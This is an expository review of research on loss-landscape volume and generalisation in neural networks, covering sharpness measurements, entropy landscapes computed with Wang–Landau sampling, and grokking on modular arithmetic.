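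One group was 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. A negative correlation means sharper models made fewer errors. For 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task from different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

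To test whether dataset size, architecture or an incomplete fit might explain these results, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalised the outputs. For the transformers, it reached −0.68 without that normalisation. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error, and a high learning rate helps in some settings and harms in others.

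The study doesn't test the effect of dataset size, because it deliberately compares models with identical training sets. It does show that the favourable SAM and batch-size results on MNIST don't extend to all networks.

### Why the volume does not level off

If the mean loss settles down as the dataset grows, one might expect the volume to do so too. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2024), in *Unraveling the Hessian*, examine how much one added example changes the landscape. For any fixed parameter setting θ,

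L_(k+1)(θ) − L_k(θ) = (ℓ_(k+1)(θ) − L_k(θ)) / (k + 1)

where L_k is the mean loss on the first k examples and ℓ_(k+1) is the loss on the next one. For fully connected networks with bounded weights, they prove that this difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/k near a minimum. Their proof assumes that the same point is a minimum both before and after the new example. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, drop that assumption and obtain a matching rate of 1/k² for the average squared change, using a quadratic approximation.

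These bounds do not rule out the power law on MNIST. With α = −0.1835, one extra image shortens the radius by about 0.3% at 60 images and about 0.0003% at 60,000, so the effect of a single image also falls as 1/k. But each tenfold increase in data adds ten times as many images as the previous one, which offsets the smaller effect per image, so the radius still shrinks by about a third each time.

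The case for a plateau relies on the earlier argument that, under mean loss, the region around a fixed parameter setting either approaches a definite size or disappears as the dataset grows. The power law describes the volume around a different network at each dataset size, so this argument does not apply to it directly. The argument would apply only if the networks stopped changing in ways that affect the volume.

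Another possible explanation is that more images add curvature along directions that were previously flat. This can greatly reduce the true volume while hardly changing the radii along random directions. In a quadratic bowl with many parameters, the radius along a typical random direction depends on the average of all N curvatures. In the earlier example with two weights, a second training example turned the low-loss strip into a disc by changing the curvatures from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, which leaves their average the same. The longest of 500 radii can still fall in this way when very few directions are curved, but a steady fall in typical radii requires the average curvature to rise. If a radius shrinks to 0.28 of its length, the average curvature has risen to about 13 times its earlier value. Networks trained on more images must then be more sensitive, per image, to changes in their weights.

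Direct measurements of curvature support the same conclusion. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, using gradient descent with steps small enough to follow a smooth path. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, a common measure of sharpness, rose more during training on larger subsets.

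Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, offer a reason. They analyse a linear network with one unit per layer, trained with mean squared error, and define the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ d_i² / σ_i²

Here σ_i measures how strongly the images vary along direction i, and d_i is the part of the labels along that direction. A linear model needs a weight of d_i/σ_i in that direction, so weak patterns in the images require large weights. Q is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits every label. Each new image adds a condition that the vector must satisfy, so Q cannot fall as long as an exact fit remains possible.

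For a network with D layers, where D here no longer means dataset size, the predicted sharpness is approximately

(σ_1² / n) Q^((D−1)/D)

where σ_1 is the largest of the σ_i and n is the number of images. On photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the average Q rose from 0.22 with 100 images to 44.44 with 1,000. Over the same range, the predicted sharpness rose from 365 to 5,243 for two layers and from 231 to 16,391 for five. In wider networks, Yoo and colleagues found correlations between predicted and measured sharpness of 0.99 for a linear network and 0.81 for a nonlinear one, each at a fixed dataset size.

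Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also study linear networks with mean squared error, but they find that sharpness does not depend on the number of images, and they note that this disagrees with Cohen and colleagues. Their formula for an exact fit with L layers is

λ_max = L (‖X‖² / n)^(1/L) (‖Y‖² / n)^(1−1/L)

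where ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ are the largest singular values of the tables of inputs and labels. Both squares grow in proportion to n, so the number of images cancels out. Experiments with 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 images agreed with this.

The two theories differ mainly in their assumptions about the images. Singh and colleagues first whiten the inputs, transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. Every σ_i² then equals n, and with labels of +1 and −1 the difficulty Q is 1 at any dataset size, so the formula of Yoo and colleagues also gives constant sharpness. Real images vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many, and the weak directions make Q grow with dataset size. Singh and colleagues' predictions failed when they left the inputs unwhitened.

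Under their formula, imbalance also makes solutions sharper, since ‖Y‖²/n is the share of the largest class. With four layers, raising that share from 10% to 90% multiplies the sharpness by about 5. This is consistent with the MNIST result, where volume grew with imbalance, because that network stayed fixed, while the formula applies to networks trained separately on balanced and unbalanced data.

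Dataset difficulty is a plausible reason for the falling volumes, especially if weights really grow with the dataset, but this has not yet been demonstrated. The theory concerns squared error and the largest curvature, whereas the power law describes distances to a loss threshold. Yoo and colleagues also caution that with the standard classification loss, sharpness falls again at the end of training because the network keeps increasing its margins. The fitted range ends at 60,000 images, where the MNIST network still misclassifies about 2% of test images. A plateau could begin with larger datasets, once additional images no longer change what the network has to learn.

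### Evidence from language models

Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether language models show a similar relation between volume and data. The training loss of a language model stays far above 0.1, so testing this would require setting the threshold a fixed amount above each model's own loss.

The closest evidence comes from adding random noise to the weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) does this to models pre-trained with the same settings but on different numbers of tokens (words or parts of words). Noise of a fixed size raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss), and this rise grew steadily with the number of tokens. As in the image results, models trained on more data were better but more sensitive.

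The perplexity after adding noise, by contrast, fell at first, because the original model was improving faster than its sensitivity was increasing, and rose later. A region defined by a fixed loss level could therefore grow and then shrink, while a region defined relative to the model's own loss only shrinks over the same range.

Other measurements, made on language models, disagree about whether basins widen or shrink during training. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the basin around a model gradually widens during pre-training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters and found that sharpness starts high and drops early in training. Later, the width depended largely on batch size. Smaller batches gave wider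 basins and larger batches gave deeper ones, so the flatter model did not necessarily have the lower loss. Scherlis and Belrose found that local volumes for Pythia shrank throughout training, but they required the model's outputs to stay nearly the same, not just its loss to stay low.

In a single pre-training run, the number of optimisation steps grows with the amount of text, and the learning rate usually changes too. Any of these can alter the width of a basin. Separating the effect of data would require training separate models on nested datasets until each model's loss settles, then measuring them all in the same landscapes, as in the MNIST experiment.

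## Entropy landscapes: counting fitting networks by test performance

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation methods from statistical physics to measure total volumes in parameter space. The method covers all parameter settings inside a chosen box and sorts them by training loss and test performance. Measuring one minimum at a time cannot show whether good networks occupy more of parameter space than bad ones, and guessing parameters at random soon takes too much computation.

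### Entropy and equilibrium accuracy

In physics, the entropy of a system at a given energy is the logarithm of the volume of all states with that energy. Yang and colleagues treat a network's parameters as the positions of atoms and its training loss as the energy. They then define

S(L, A) = ln V(L, A)

where V(L, A) is the total volume of parameter settings with training loss L and test accuracy A. In practice, L and A each stand for a narrow range of values, called a bin. In regression tasks, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, test loss takes the place of test accuracy.

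A difference in entropy gives a ratio of volumes. For example, if S is higher by 20 at 85% accuracy than at 75%, with the same training loss, the networks with 85% accuracy have e^20 times the volume, or about 490 million times. The equilibrium accuracy at training loss L is the average

⟨A⟩(L) = ∫ A exp(S(L, A)) dA / ∫ exp(S(L, A)) dA

in which each accuracy counts in proportion to its volume. It is the expected test accuracy of a network drawn uniformly from all those in the box with that training loss. A "high-entropy" or "equilibrium" network is thus simply a typical one for its loss.

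Guess and Check, by contrast, accepts any network that makes no training errors, whatever its loss. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume below a loss threshold lies close to the threshold. In a quadratic bowl with 1,000 parameters, 99.3% of that volume has a loss within 1% of the threshold. Equilibrium networks at a very low loss can therefore be a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of the networks that fit the data. The volume shares in an entropy landscape apply to one loss level at a time, much like the loss bins Chiang and colleagues used.

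### The Wang–Landau walk

Counting the settings directly is infeasible even for small networks. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single-layer network with 100 weights, each either +1 or −1. It has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and checking one every nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. A random walk through parameter space that accepts every move doesn't help, because it visits each loss bin in proportion to its volume and would almost never reach a low loss.

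Wang and Landau published a solution in 2001. Their walk builds up a penalty on the bins it has already visited:

1. Set the penalty of every bin to zero and start from any parameter setting.
2. Propose a small random change, and compute the training loss and test accuracy of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, exp(S_old − S_new)), where S_old and S_new are the current penalties of the bins before and after the change. Otherwise stay put.
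4. Add an amount F to the penalty of the bin where the walk now is, and count the visit.
5. Once the walk has visited all bins about equally often, reset the counts, halve F and continue. Stop when F is tiny.

A common test for step 5 is that the least-visited bin has at least 80% of the average number of visits.

The accumulated penalty ends up equal to the entropy, apart from a constant. Suppose there are two bins with volumes of 1,000 and 1. At first the walk spends nearly all its time in the large bin, so the penalty there grows much faster. The walk visits a bin with volume V and penalty S in proportion to V exp(−S), so visits become equal when the large bin's penalty is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. From then on both penalties grow at the same rate, and the difference between them stays equal to the difference in entropy. With more bins, visits are equal when V exp(−S) is the same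 for every bin, which gives S = ln V + constant.

A large F lets the walk explore quickly but gives a rough estimate, because at F = 1 each visit changes the bin's estimated volume by a factor of 2.7. Repeatedly halving F refines the estimate.

Mele and colleagues applied the walk to networks with binary weights and sorted them by training error alone. One of their tasks had 60 points in two clouds, one for each class. When the clouds were far apart, the most common training errors were near 0% or 100%. Swapping the labels of more points moved the most common errors towards 50%. This suggests that false labels reduce the total volume of fitting networks, as well as the local volumes in the poisoning experiments. The counts do not use a test set, so they do not show how the fitting networks would perform on new data.

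### Using gradients to move the walk

In a network with thousands of parameters, almost any random change to a low-loss setting raises the loss, so a walk made of random steps has to move very slowly. Yang and colleagues therefore use Wang–Landau molecular dynamics for larger networks, which replaces random proposals with forces computed from gradients. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, who adopted the same method, give the equation of motion as

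d²c_i/dt² = −(∂S/∂ln L)(∂ln L/∂c_i) − (∂S/∂A)(∂A/∂c_i)

where c_i is the i-th parameter and S is the current penalty. The left side is the parameter's acceleration. The right side is a force towards losses and accuracies with a lower penalty, which are those the walk has visited less. Unlike gradient descent, this force often pushes the network towards a higher loss. Friction and small random kicks keep the average speed of the parameters steady.

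After each step, the program adds a narrow bump to the penalty at the current loss and accuracy. The bumps grow at first and later shrink in inverse proportion to time, which serves the same purpose as halving F. Test accuracy jumps when the predicted class of an example changes, so it has no useful gradient, and the force uses a smooth approximation instead.

The computation per step grows linearly with the number of parameters, but the walks are long. For a one-layer transformer, Zhang, Shang and colleagues needed about 100 hours of GPU time per million steps, and they ran walks of 20 to 80 million steps. They stopped when the landscape no longer changed much, a practical criterion that doesn't prove the walk found every low-loss region.

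Using test data to steer the walk does not bias the result towards networks with high test accuracy. The force pushes the network towards low accuracies as readily as high ones, and the equilibrium average then gives each accuracy its estimated volume. However, the method is only suitable for measuring volumes, since a training method may not use the test set.

### Why the parameter space needs walls

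In an unbounded parameter space, low-loss volumes would be infinite and the walk could drift outwards forever. Yang and colleagues therefore restrict every parameter to the range from −2/√W to 2/√W, where W is the number of neurons in a layer. This is ±0.82 for six neurons and ±0.063 for a thousand. Weights drawn uniformly from this range have a variance of 4/(3W), not far from the 2/W of Gaussian Kaiming initialisation, so the restriction acts as a prior with roughly the scale of ordinary starting weights.

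The walls also stop a network from lowering its loss indefinitely just by scaling up its weights. It can reach a very low loss only if its outputs separate the classes widely with weights of limited size. That should favour decision boundaries well away from the training examples. Equilibrium networks at low loss may therefore generalise better than the networks that Guess and Check returns, even under the same prior.

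This can also distort comparisons with ordinary training. If the optimiser can use weights outside the box, it can reach the same loss with a decision boundary closer to the training examples. Part of any advantage for the equilibrium networks would then come from the limit on their weights. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found some evidence of this in modular arithmetic, where the advantage was much smaller when they held the sampled and trained networks to the same overall weight size.

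### Spirals

The approach began with a small study by Ge Zhang, who also co-wrote the later work. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used networks to classify points by which of two interlocking spiral arms they lay on, with 40 training points, 20 on each arm. The smallest network had 116 parameters. Zhang used the original version of the walk, with random steps, and ran 10,000 stages of 3.2 million proposed steps for each pair of training and test sets.

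For comparison, Zhang trained 100 networks of each size with the Adam optimiser, using all 40 points at every step. The table gives their average test accuracy after 5,000 passes through the data, and the equilibrium accuracy at the same training loss.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Parameters | Trained with Adam | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 116 | 74% | 85% |
| 3 | 8 | 186 | 77% | 87% |
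| 4 | 6 | 158 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 8 | 258 | 78% | 87% |

The trained networks made about 1.7 times as many errors on new points as typical networks with the same loss. After only 2,000 passes, the gap was slightly wider, at 11 to 12 percentage points instead of 9 to 11. Zhang does not mention keeping the trained networks inside the box, so their losses may be low partly because their weights grew beyond it.

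Zhang also measured the entropy of networks with perfect training accuracy, regardless of their loss, which is the condition Guess and Check uses. Under this condition, adding layers shifted the volume towards higher test accuracy, while adding neurons to each layer shifted it towards lower test accuracy. Zhang found the second result counterintuitive and had no explanation for it.

### House prices, images and polymers

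Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to larger networks and real data, mostly using SGD as the conventional method. They found that equilibrium networks generally do better on test data than conventionally trained networks with the same training loss, and they call this the high-entropy advantage. They report it again for the spirals, and also for a tabular dataset used to predict house prices. Half of the 1,460 houses in that dataset served as training data.

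Pakman and colleagues used two image recognition tasks. The first was MNIST, with 250 training images and a network of only 362 parameters. The high-entropy networks reached a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. The second was telling deer from frogs in CIFAR-10, with 2,500 training images and a residual network of 43,604 parameters. This is much easier than the usual test of sorting all ten classes. Summarising all their experiments, they describe the test performance with the most volume as similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD in many of the models.

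The last task was to predict the band gaps of polymers, which determine how well the materials conduct electricity. A frozen, pre-trained encoder converts each polymer's written description into a list of numbers, and a regression head, a small network of 38,501 parameters, turns these numbers into a band gap. Yang and colleagues present this as their language-modelling example, though they sampled only the regression head, which does not generate or predict text. The equilibrium heads did slightly better than the heads trained with SGD, or no better.

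The result therefore concerns the volume of good and bad heads for one fixed encoder. It shows that the method can handle tens of thousands of parameters on top of learned features, but not that language models that generalise well fill more of parameter space than those that don't. Gradient-based training had already produced the encoder and the features it extracts from polymer descriptions. The advantage may have been so small because, with good features, most heads that fit the training data give similar predictions, so it makes little difference which one a method finds.

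### The advantage shrinks with width

The high-entropy advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in the width comparison it had disappeared by 1,000 neurons. At that width, Yang and colleagues used Adam instead of SGD to train the networks they compared with the equilibrium networks, so the change of optimiser could account for some of the difference.

The gap could close because trained networks improve with width, because typical networks get worse, or both. Earlier results offer some support for each. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped SGD much more than it helped random guessing. In Zhang's spiral experiments, networks with perfect training accuracy got worse at equilibrium as they got wider. The gap's disappearance also fits the close agreement between SGD and random sampling that Mingard and colleagues found at a similar width.

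The trend limits how far the results for narrow networks can explain modern deep learning. A network with 362 parameters has little spare capacity when it fits 250 images, and gradient descent may get stuck in ways that are rare in large networks. Wide networks, which have far more parameters than they need, are more relevant, and among them the typical fitting network did no better on test data than the trained one.

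### Does beating SGD show that volume explains SGD?

The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), presents the advantage as "a thermodynamic explanation for neural network generalizability" because networks that generalise occupy more of the parameter space at low training loss. Pakman and colleagues also take the measurements as support for the volume hypothesis. They define the hypothesis in terms of volume share, and by that definition they are right, at least for the tasks, boxes and loss levels measured.

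Explaining the success of ordinary training by volume also requires assuming that SGD picks networks at a given loss in proportion to their volume. The high-entropy advantage is evidence against this assumption. If it were true, the average test accuracy of SGD-trained networks would equal the equilibrium accuracy, apart from chance variation. On the spirals, the averages over 100 trained networks were 9 to 12 percentage points lower in all eight comparisons. Even if the accuracy of single runs varied by 10 points, chance would move such an average by only about one point. The training procedure must therefore favour some networks for reasons other than volume, which in this case lowers test accuracy.

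Suppose again that networks with 85% accuracy have e^20 times the volume of those with 75%, but that training returns the 75% networks more often. Per unit of volume, the optimiser must then be more than e^20 times as likely to return a 75% network as an 85% one, which outweighs the difference in volume. Volume might still explain why training avoids even worse networks, but comparing averages cannot show this.

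Zhang's paper suggests that badly overfitted networks have too little entropy to be a probable result of training. But it also concludes from the table that a typically trained network is in a "non-equilibrium state", and outside equilibrium a network's entropy does not determine how likely training is to produce it. Later papers from the same group are more explicit. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) states that AdamW "does not bias toward high-entropy regions", even with a constraint on the size of the weights.

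A defender of the volume explanation could reply that training heads towards equilibrium but stops too soon. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this view of modular arithmetic in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*. They argue that AdamW lowers the loss quickly, then lingers among low-entropy networks because the gradients have become weak. The spiral results are consistent with this view, since the gap narrowed by one to three points between 2,000 and 5,000 passes. If the view is correct, volume predicts where a network would end up after a very long time, but it explains the results of ordinary training only for networks that get close to equilibrium before training stops.

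A gap of zero would be better evidence for the volume explanation than a gap in favour of the equilibrium networks, but it would not be conclusive, because two methods can have the same average accuracy and still find different networks. Mingard and colleagues made a stricter comparison by checking whether SGD and random sampling produced the same functions with similar frequencies. A comparable test here would keep the trained networks inside the same box, stop training at the same loss, and compare the distribution of their test accuracies with the one the entropy landscape predicts.

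In Peleg and Hein's experiments, properly initialised SGD did better than typical fitting networks, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains the difference. But the spiral task had only 40 training points and the MNIST task only 250 images. The entropy comparison also held the training loss equal inside a bounded box, which alone could raise the accuracy of the typical network.

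These landscapes also don't show whether volumes grow or shrink as training data are added. The molecular-dynamics method determines S = ln V only up to an unknown constant, so one can compare volumes within a landscape but not between landscapes for different training sets. Zhang's original version avoids this problem by expressing each volume as a fraction of the whole box, but all of its training sets had 40 points.

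## Modular arithmetic and the swiss roll

In image classification, the minimum that training finds is always the largest of those sampled, and its volume falls smoothly as the dataset grows. Neither holds for modular arithmetic, where networks can also switch from memorising to generalising long after they have fitted the training data. Measurements of local and total volume seem to conflict on whether this switch leads to a smaller or larger region.

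### Modular addition and grokking

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 97 + 13. The full addition table for the numbers from 0 to 96 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The network trains on some of the entries and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 61 comes after 60. A blind guess is right about 1% of the time.

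Alethea Power and colleagues discovered grokking on tasks of this kind, using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed near chance until much later, when it rose sharply. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reproduced this in a network with a single hidden layer, using squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, without weight decay or any other regularisation. If the training set contains less than a certain fraction of the table, the network memorises its training pairs and never generalises. That fraction depends on the operation and the optimiser.

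Gromov also wrote down weights that solve modular addition. For inputs n and m, hidden unit k computes the sum of two waves,

cos(2πkn/p + φ_1) + cos(2πkm/p + φ_2)

and squares it. The phases φ_1 and φ_2 differ from unit to unit. The square contains the term cos(2πk(n + m)/p + φ_1 + φ_2), which depends only on the sum of the inputs. The output for a candidate answer q multiplies this by cos(2πkq/p + φ_3), with φ_3 = φ_1 + φ_2, and adds up the results from all hidden units. The main part of the total is proportional to

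Σ_k cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

Every wave in this sum is at its peak when q is the right answer, and the waves cancel for any other q. The leftover terms have random phases and also roughly cancel if the network is wide enough. Gromov found that gradient descent and AdamW arrive at nearly the same solution.

Most tables have no such pattern. There are 97^9,409 ways to fill in a table modulo 97, and no network can predict the missing entries of a random one. Networks also failed to generalise on the simple formula n³ + nm² + m, even when the training set contained more than 90% of the table.

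### When the found minimum is not the largest

Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic with base 97. As with images, they used datasets of increasing size and measured the local volume of every minimum in each dataset's loss landscape. In the landscape for only 188 training pairs, the minimum found by training on those pairs had the largest volume and generalised poorly, matching the result for images. But with larger datasets, the minimum found by training on a dataset was sometimes smaller in that dataset's landscape than minima found by training on more data. Volume also showed no sign of following a power law in dataset size.

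These results are the opposite of those from image classification, which supported the volume hypothesis and contradicted the flat minima hypothesis. In these tasks, the larger minima come from larger datasets and tend to generalise better, as the flat minima hypothesis predicts, but training does not find them, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

One of the datasets has 2,822 examples, which Fan and colleagues describe as 33% of the dataset, but 2,822 is 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs. They do not say what the 33% is a percentage of. It is probably a training pool that excludes a tenth of the table for testing, since 2,822 is a third of the remaining 8,468 pairs. The difference matters for comparisons with other studies, because whether and when a network groks depends strongly on how much of the table it trains on.

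Fan and colleagues set the edge of the low-loss region at a loss of 0.01 in these experiments, instead of 0.1, because typical losses are much lower. Even 0.01 may be too high. If the loss is the squared error from Gromov's set-up, averaged over the 97 outputs, a network that outputs zero for every answer has a loss of 1/97, or about 0.0103. A network that gave perfect outputs for just over 3% of the training pairs and zeros for the rest would then count as inside the region. Fan and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.001, which excludes such networks, and saw the same trends.

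The swiss roll task, which is to separate two interlocking spirals, gave similar results. The network had five hidden layers of 32 neurons. With larger datasets, the minimum found by training was again not always the largest. Even in the loss landscape for only 20 points, the minima from the smallest and largest datasets were so close in size that the choice of threshold could reverse their order. Only the minima from intermediate-sized datasets were clearly smaller. Adding a sixth hidden layer did not change the trends.

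In both tasks, volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. For the larger datasets, the differences may be within the estimation error. The results therefore show that the strong bias towards large minima in image classification is not universal, but they are weak evidence that training is biased towards small ones.

### Many small minima

Fan and colleagues defend the volume hypothesis by noting that it concerns total volume. Suppose a minimum from a larger dataset has 10^50 times the volume of the one that training found. If the landscape contains 10^60 minima of the smaller size and only 10^5 of the larger size, the smaller ones have 100,000 times the total volume, so a random draw in proportion to volume would return one of them 99,999 times out of 100,000.

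Some of the ways in which minima multiply do not help this defence, because they multiply large minima as well as small ones. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function, so every minimum has a huge number of identical copies. The extra small minima must differ in some other way, for instance in what they compute. In modular arithmetic, many different functions fit the training data. With 2,822 training pairs, 6,587 entries of the table remain, and only one of the 97^6,587, or about 10^13,087, ways to fill them in is correct.

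Even so, a difference in size could outweigh the difference in number. A network of Gromov's design with 500 hidden units has 145,500 parameters. If the region of the correct function were 23% wider in every direction than the region of each wrong function, it would have about as much volume as all 10^13,087 wrong ones combined. The question therefore can't be answered from the size or the number of minima alone.

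The defence also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Finding the largest minimum counts in its favour, while finding a smaller one can be explained by saying there may be many others like it. Fan and colleagues offer two pieces of indirect support. First, the volumes are similar, so the smaller minima would need to be only modestly more numerous to outweigh the larger ones. Second, sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat minima, improved accuracy most on the swiss roll with little data. That would make sense if ordinary training there usually ended in one of many small minima, but equally if flat minima did better on that task whatever their number.

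Measuring the total volume without relying on the minima that training finds makes the hypothesis testable again. Guess and Check does this for very small training sets, and entropy landscapes do it for larger ones. If networks with the test accuracy that training usually reaches occupied only a small share of the volume that fits the training data, one could not defend the hypothesis by appealing to minima that training didn't find.

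*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) argues that the amount of data determines which solutions exist. With plenty of data, only generalising solutions remain, but near the boundary of this regime they coexist with memorising ones. When models were trained on addition modulo 127 with 20% of the table, the Adam optimiser found generalising solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 and memorising ones at 0.005. All three runs had the same training loss landscape, and therefore the same volumes, so volume alone cannot explain the outcome in this range.

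### Local volume falls during grokking

Fan and colleagues also followed the local volume of a single network while it grokked, using the dataset they describe as 33% of the total. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the volume shrank greatly. The volume fell steadily, starting while test accuracy was still flat. It also fell with slightly smaller training sets, on which grokking took longer. On MNIST, by contrast, training for much longer changed the volume only slightly.

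The steady decline counts against one possible explanation of grokking. If training moved randomly among many small, bad minima until it found a rare large one that generalises, the volume should rise at the transition. Fan and colleagues suggest instead that training reaches large regions first because they are easier to find, and later descends into a narrow valley. They consider this consistent with the volume hypothesis. The hypothesis explains why memorisation comes first, but not why training then leaves a large region for a smaller one with almost the same loss, so something other than local volume must drive the later stage.

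*Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) gives a reason why the valley should be narrow. The generalising solution relies on waves that add up for the right answer and cancel for the others, and small errors in their frequencies or phases spoil the cancellation. A memorising network works more like a look-up table, which is less sensitive to small errors. This argument is based on the form of the solution, without a measurement of volume. However, Gromov's analysis suggests that extra width makes the solution more robust, because each frequency then appears in several hidden units.

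The sharper network generalises here, which is odd if flat minima are supposed to generalise because they are simple. Fan and colleagues reply that a network can be simple without being flat, and cite measurements from *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024). DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on four operations modulo 113 and estimated how far each network's weights could be compressed. They replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, rounded the numbers, and kept the result if the training loss changed by less than a set amount. They then used the file size after ordinary compression as an upper bound on the network's complexity. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised.

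Flat minima tolerate coarser rounding, so a fall in complexity from rounding alone would suggest a growing volume, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues measured. But when DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, the rise and fall in complexity disappeared in some networks trained with ordinary weight decay. To see it there, they also needed the simpler matrices, which use patterns shared across many weights. A network made of cosines has such patterns, because a frequency and a phase determine a whole row of weights, even though each weight may need to be precise. The reply by Fan and colleagues is therefore plausible, though nobody has yet measured complexity and local volume on the same networks.

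Another local measure points the other way. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, as Gromov's does. They describe grokking as a move from a basin with a high learning coefficient to one with a low coefficient, and their estimates of the coefficient during training tracked the onset of generalisation. The coefficient is the exponent that sets how fast volume shrinks as the loss threshold approaches zero. In a generic solution, each distinct hidden unit in use adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, or 145 for p = 97, so a solution that needs fewer distinct units has a lower coefficient.

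A low coefficient means that volume shrinks slowly as the threshold falls, but the volume at a particular threshold can still be small. Suppose the coefficient is 100 for a memorising basin and 50 for a generalising one, and their volumes are equal at a threshold of 0.001. The memorising basin is then 10^50 times as large as the generalising one at 0.01, and 10^50 times smaller at 0.0001. The two findings can therefore both be right if the volumes become equal at some threshold below 0.01. Fan and colleagues saw the same trends at 0.001, so that threshold would have to be below 0.001.

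### Does flatness cause grokking?

Researchers have also made networks flatter on purpose to test whether this helps them generalise. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) uses grokking to separate causes of generalisation from properties that merely accompany it, and concludes that flatness is necessary. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, disputes this, noting that the evidence came from pushing networks towards sharper solutions, which delayed generalisation. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113. Sharpness-aware minimisation made them much flatter, but without weight decay they only memorised the training data. Weight decay alone produced grokking. With both, the networks generalised up to four times sooner than with weight decay alone.

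A small theoretical model in the same paper shows how flatness can miss the difference. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example. A generalising network can make do with four, one for each combination of the first two values. In both networks, each example activates exactly one unit and with the same strength, so the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is the same,

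r² + (d + 1)/r²

where r sets the scale of the weights. The generalising network has the smaller weights overall if there are enough training examples, which is why weight decay favours it.

Minima with the same average curvature can still differ in volume. With d = 20 and 1,000 training examples, the loss around the memorising network curves along 1,000 independent directions, one for each example. The four units of the generalising network have 88 parameters in total, so its loss can curve along at most 88 directions. The loss is flat along all other directions near the minimum, so the volume may be far larger. Radii along random directions mostly reflect the average curvature and would hardly reveal this difference in volume. Fan and colleagues saw a clear decline in such radii during grokking, so their networks do not follow this model exactly. Their estimates could still have missed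 a growing number of flat directions.

### Total volume favours the generalising networks

Zhang, Shang and colleagues measured total volume instead. They used a one-layer transformer and numbers modulo 67, which gives a table of 4,489 entries, and trained on half of it. With the Wang–Landau method, they estimated the entropy for each combination of training loss and test accuracy on three tasks:

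| Task, modulo 67 | Training with AdamW | Typical networks at low training loss |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Groks | Generalise |
| x² + y | Groks after a longer delay | Generalise |
| x³ + xy² + y | Never generalises | Do not generalise |

On the two learnable tasks, then, networks that generalise have higher entropy at low training loss. AdamW first reaches networks with low test accuracy and much lower entropy, and later moves to typical ones. Before this transition, the gap between trained and typical networks is far larger than on the spirals, images and polymers, particularly for x² + y. The third task uses the formula that Gromov's networks also failed to learn. Some networks reach a test accuracy of about 20% on it, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but they occupy too little volume to be typical. Volume therefore correctly predicts that long training leads to generalisation on the first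 two tasks but not on the third.

The landscapes are also evidence about why grokking takes so long. According to an earlier theory, the memorising and generalising states are like water and ice, with a barrier between them. If the barrier were one of entropy, networks with intermediate test accuracy would have much less volume than those with low or high test accuracy, and a random walk would rarely get through. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no such drop in volume. They compare grokking to the slow settling of glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves. In this analogy, AdamW's rapid reduction of the loss corresponds to the fast cooling.

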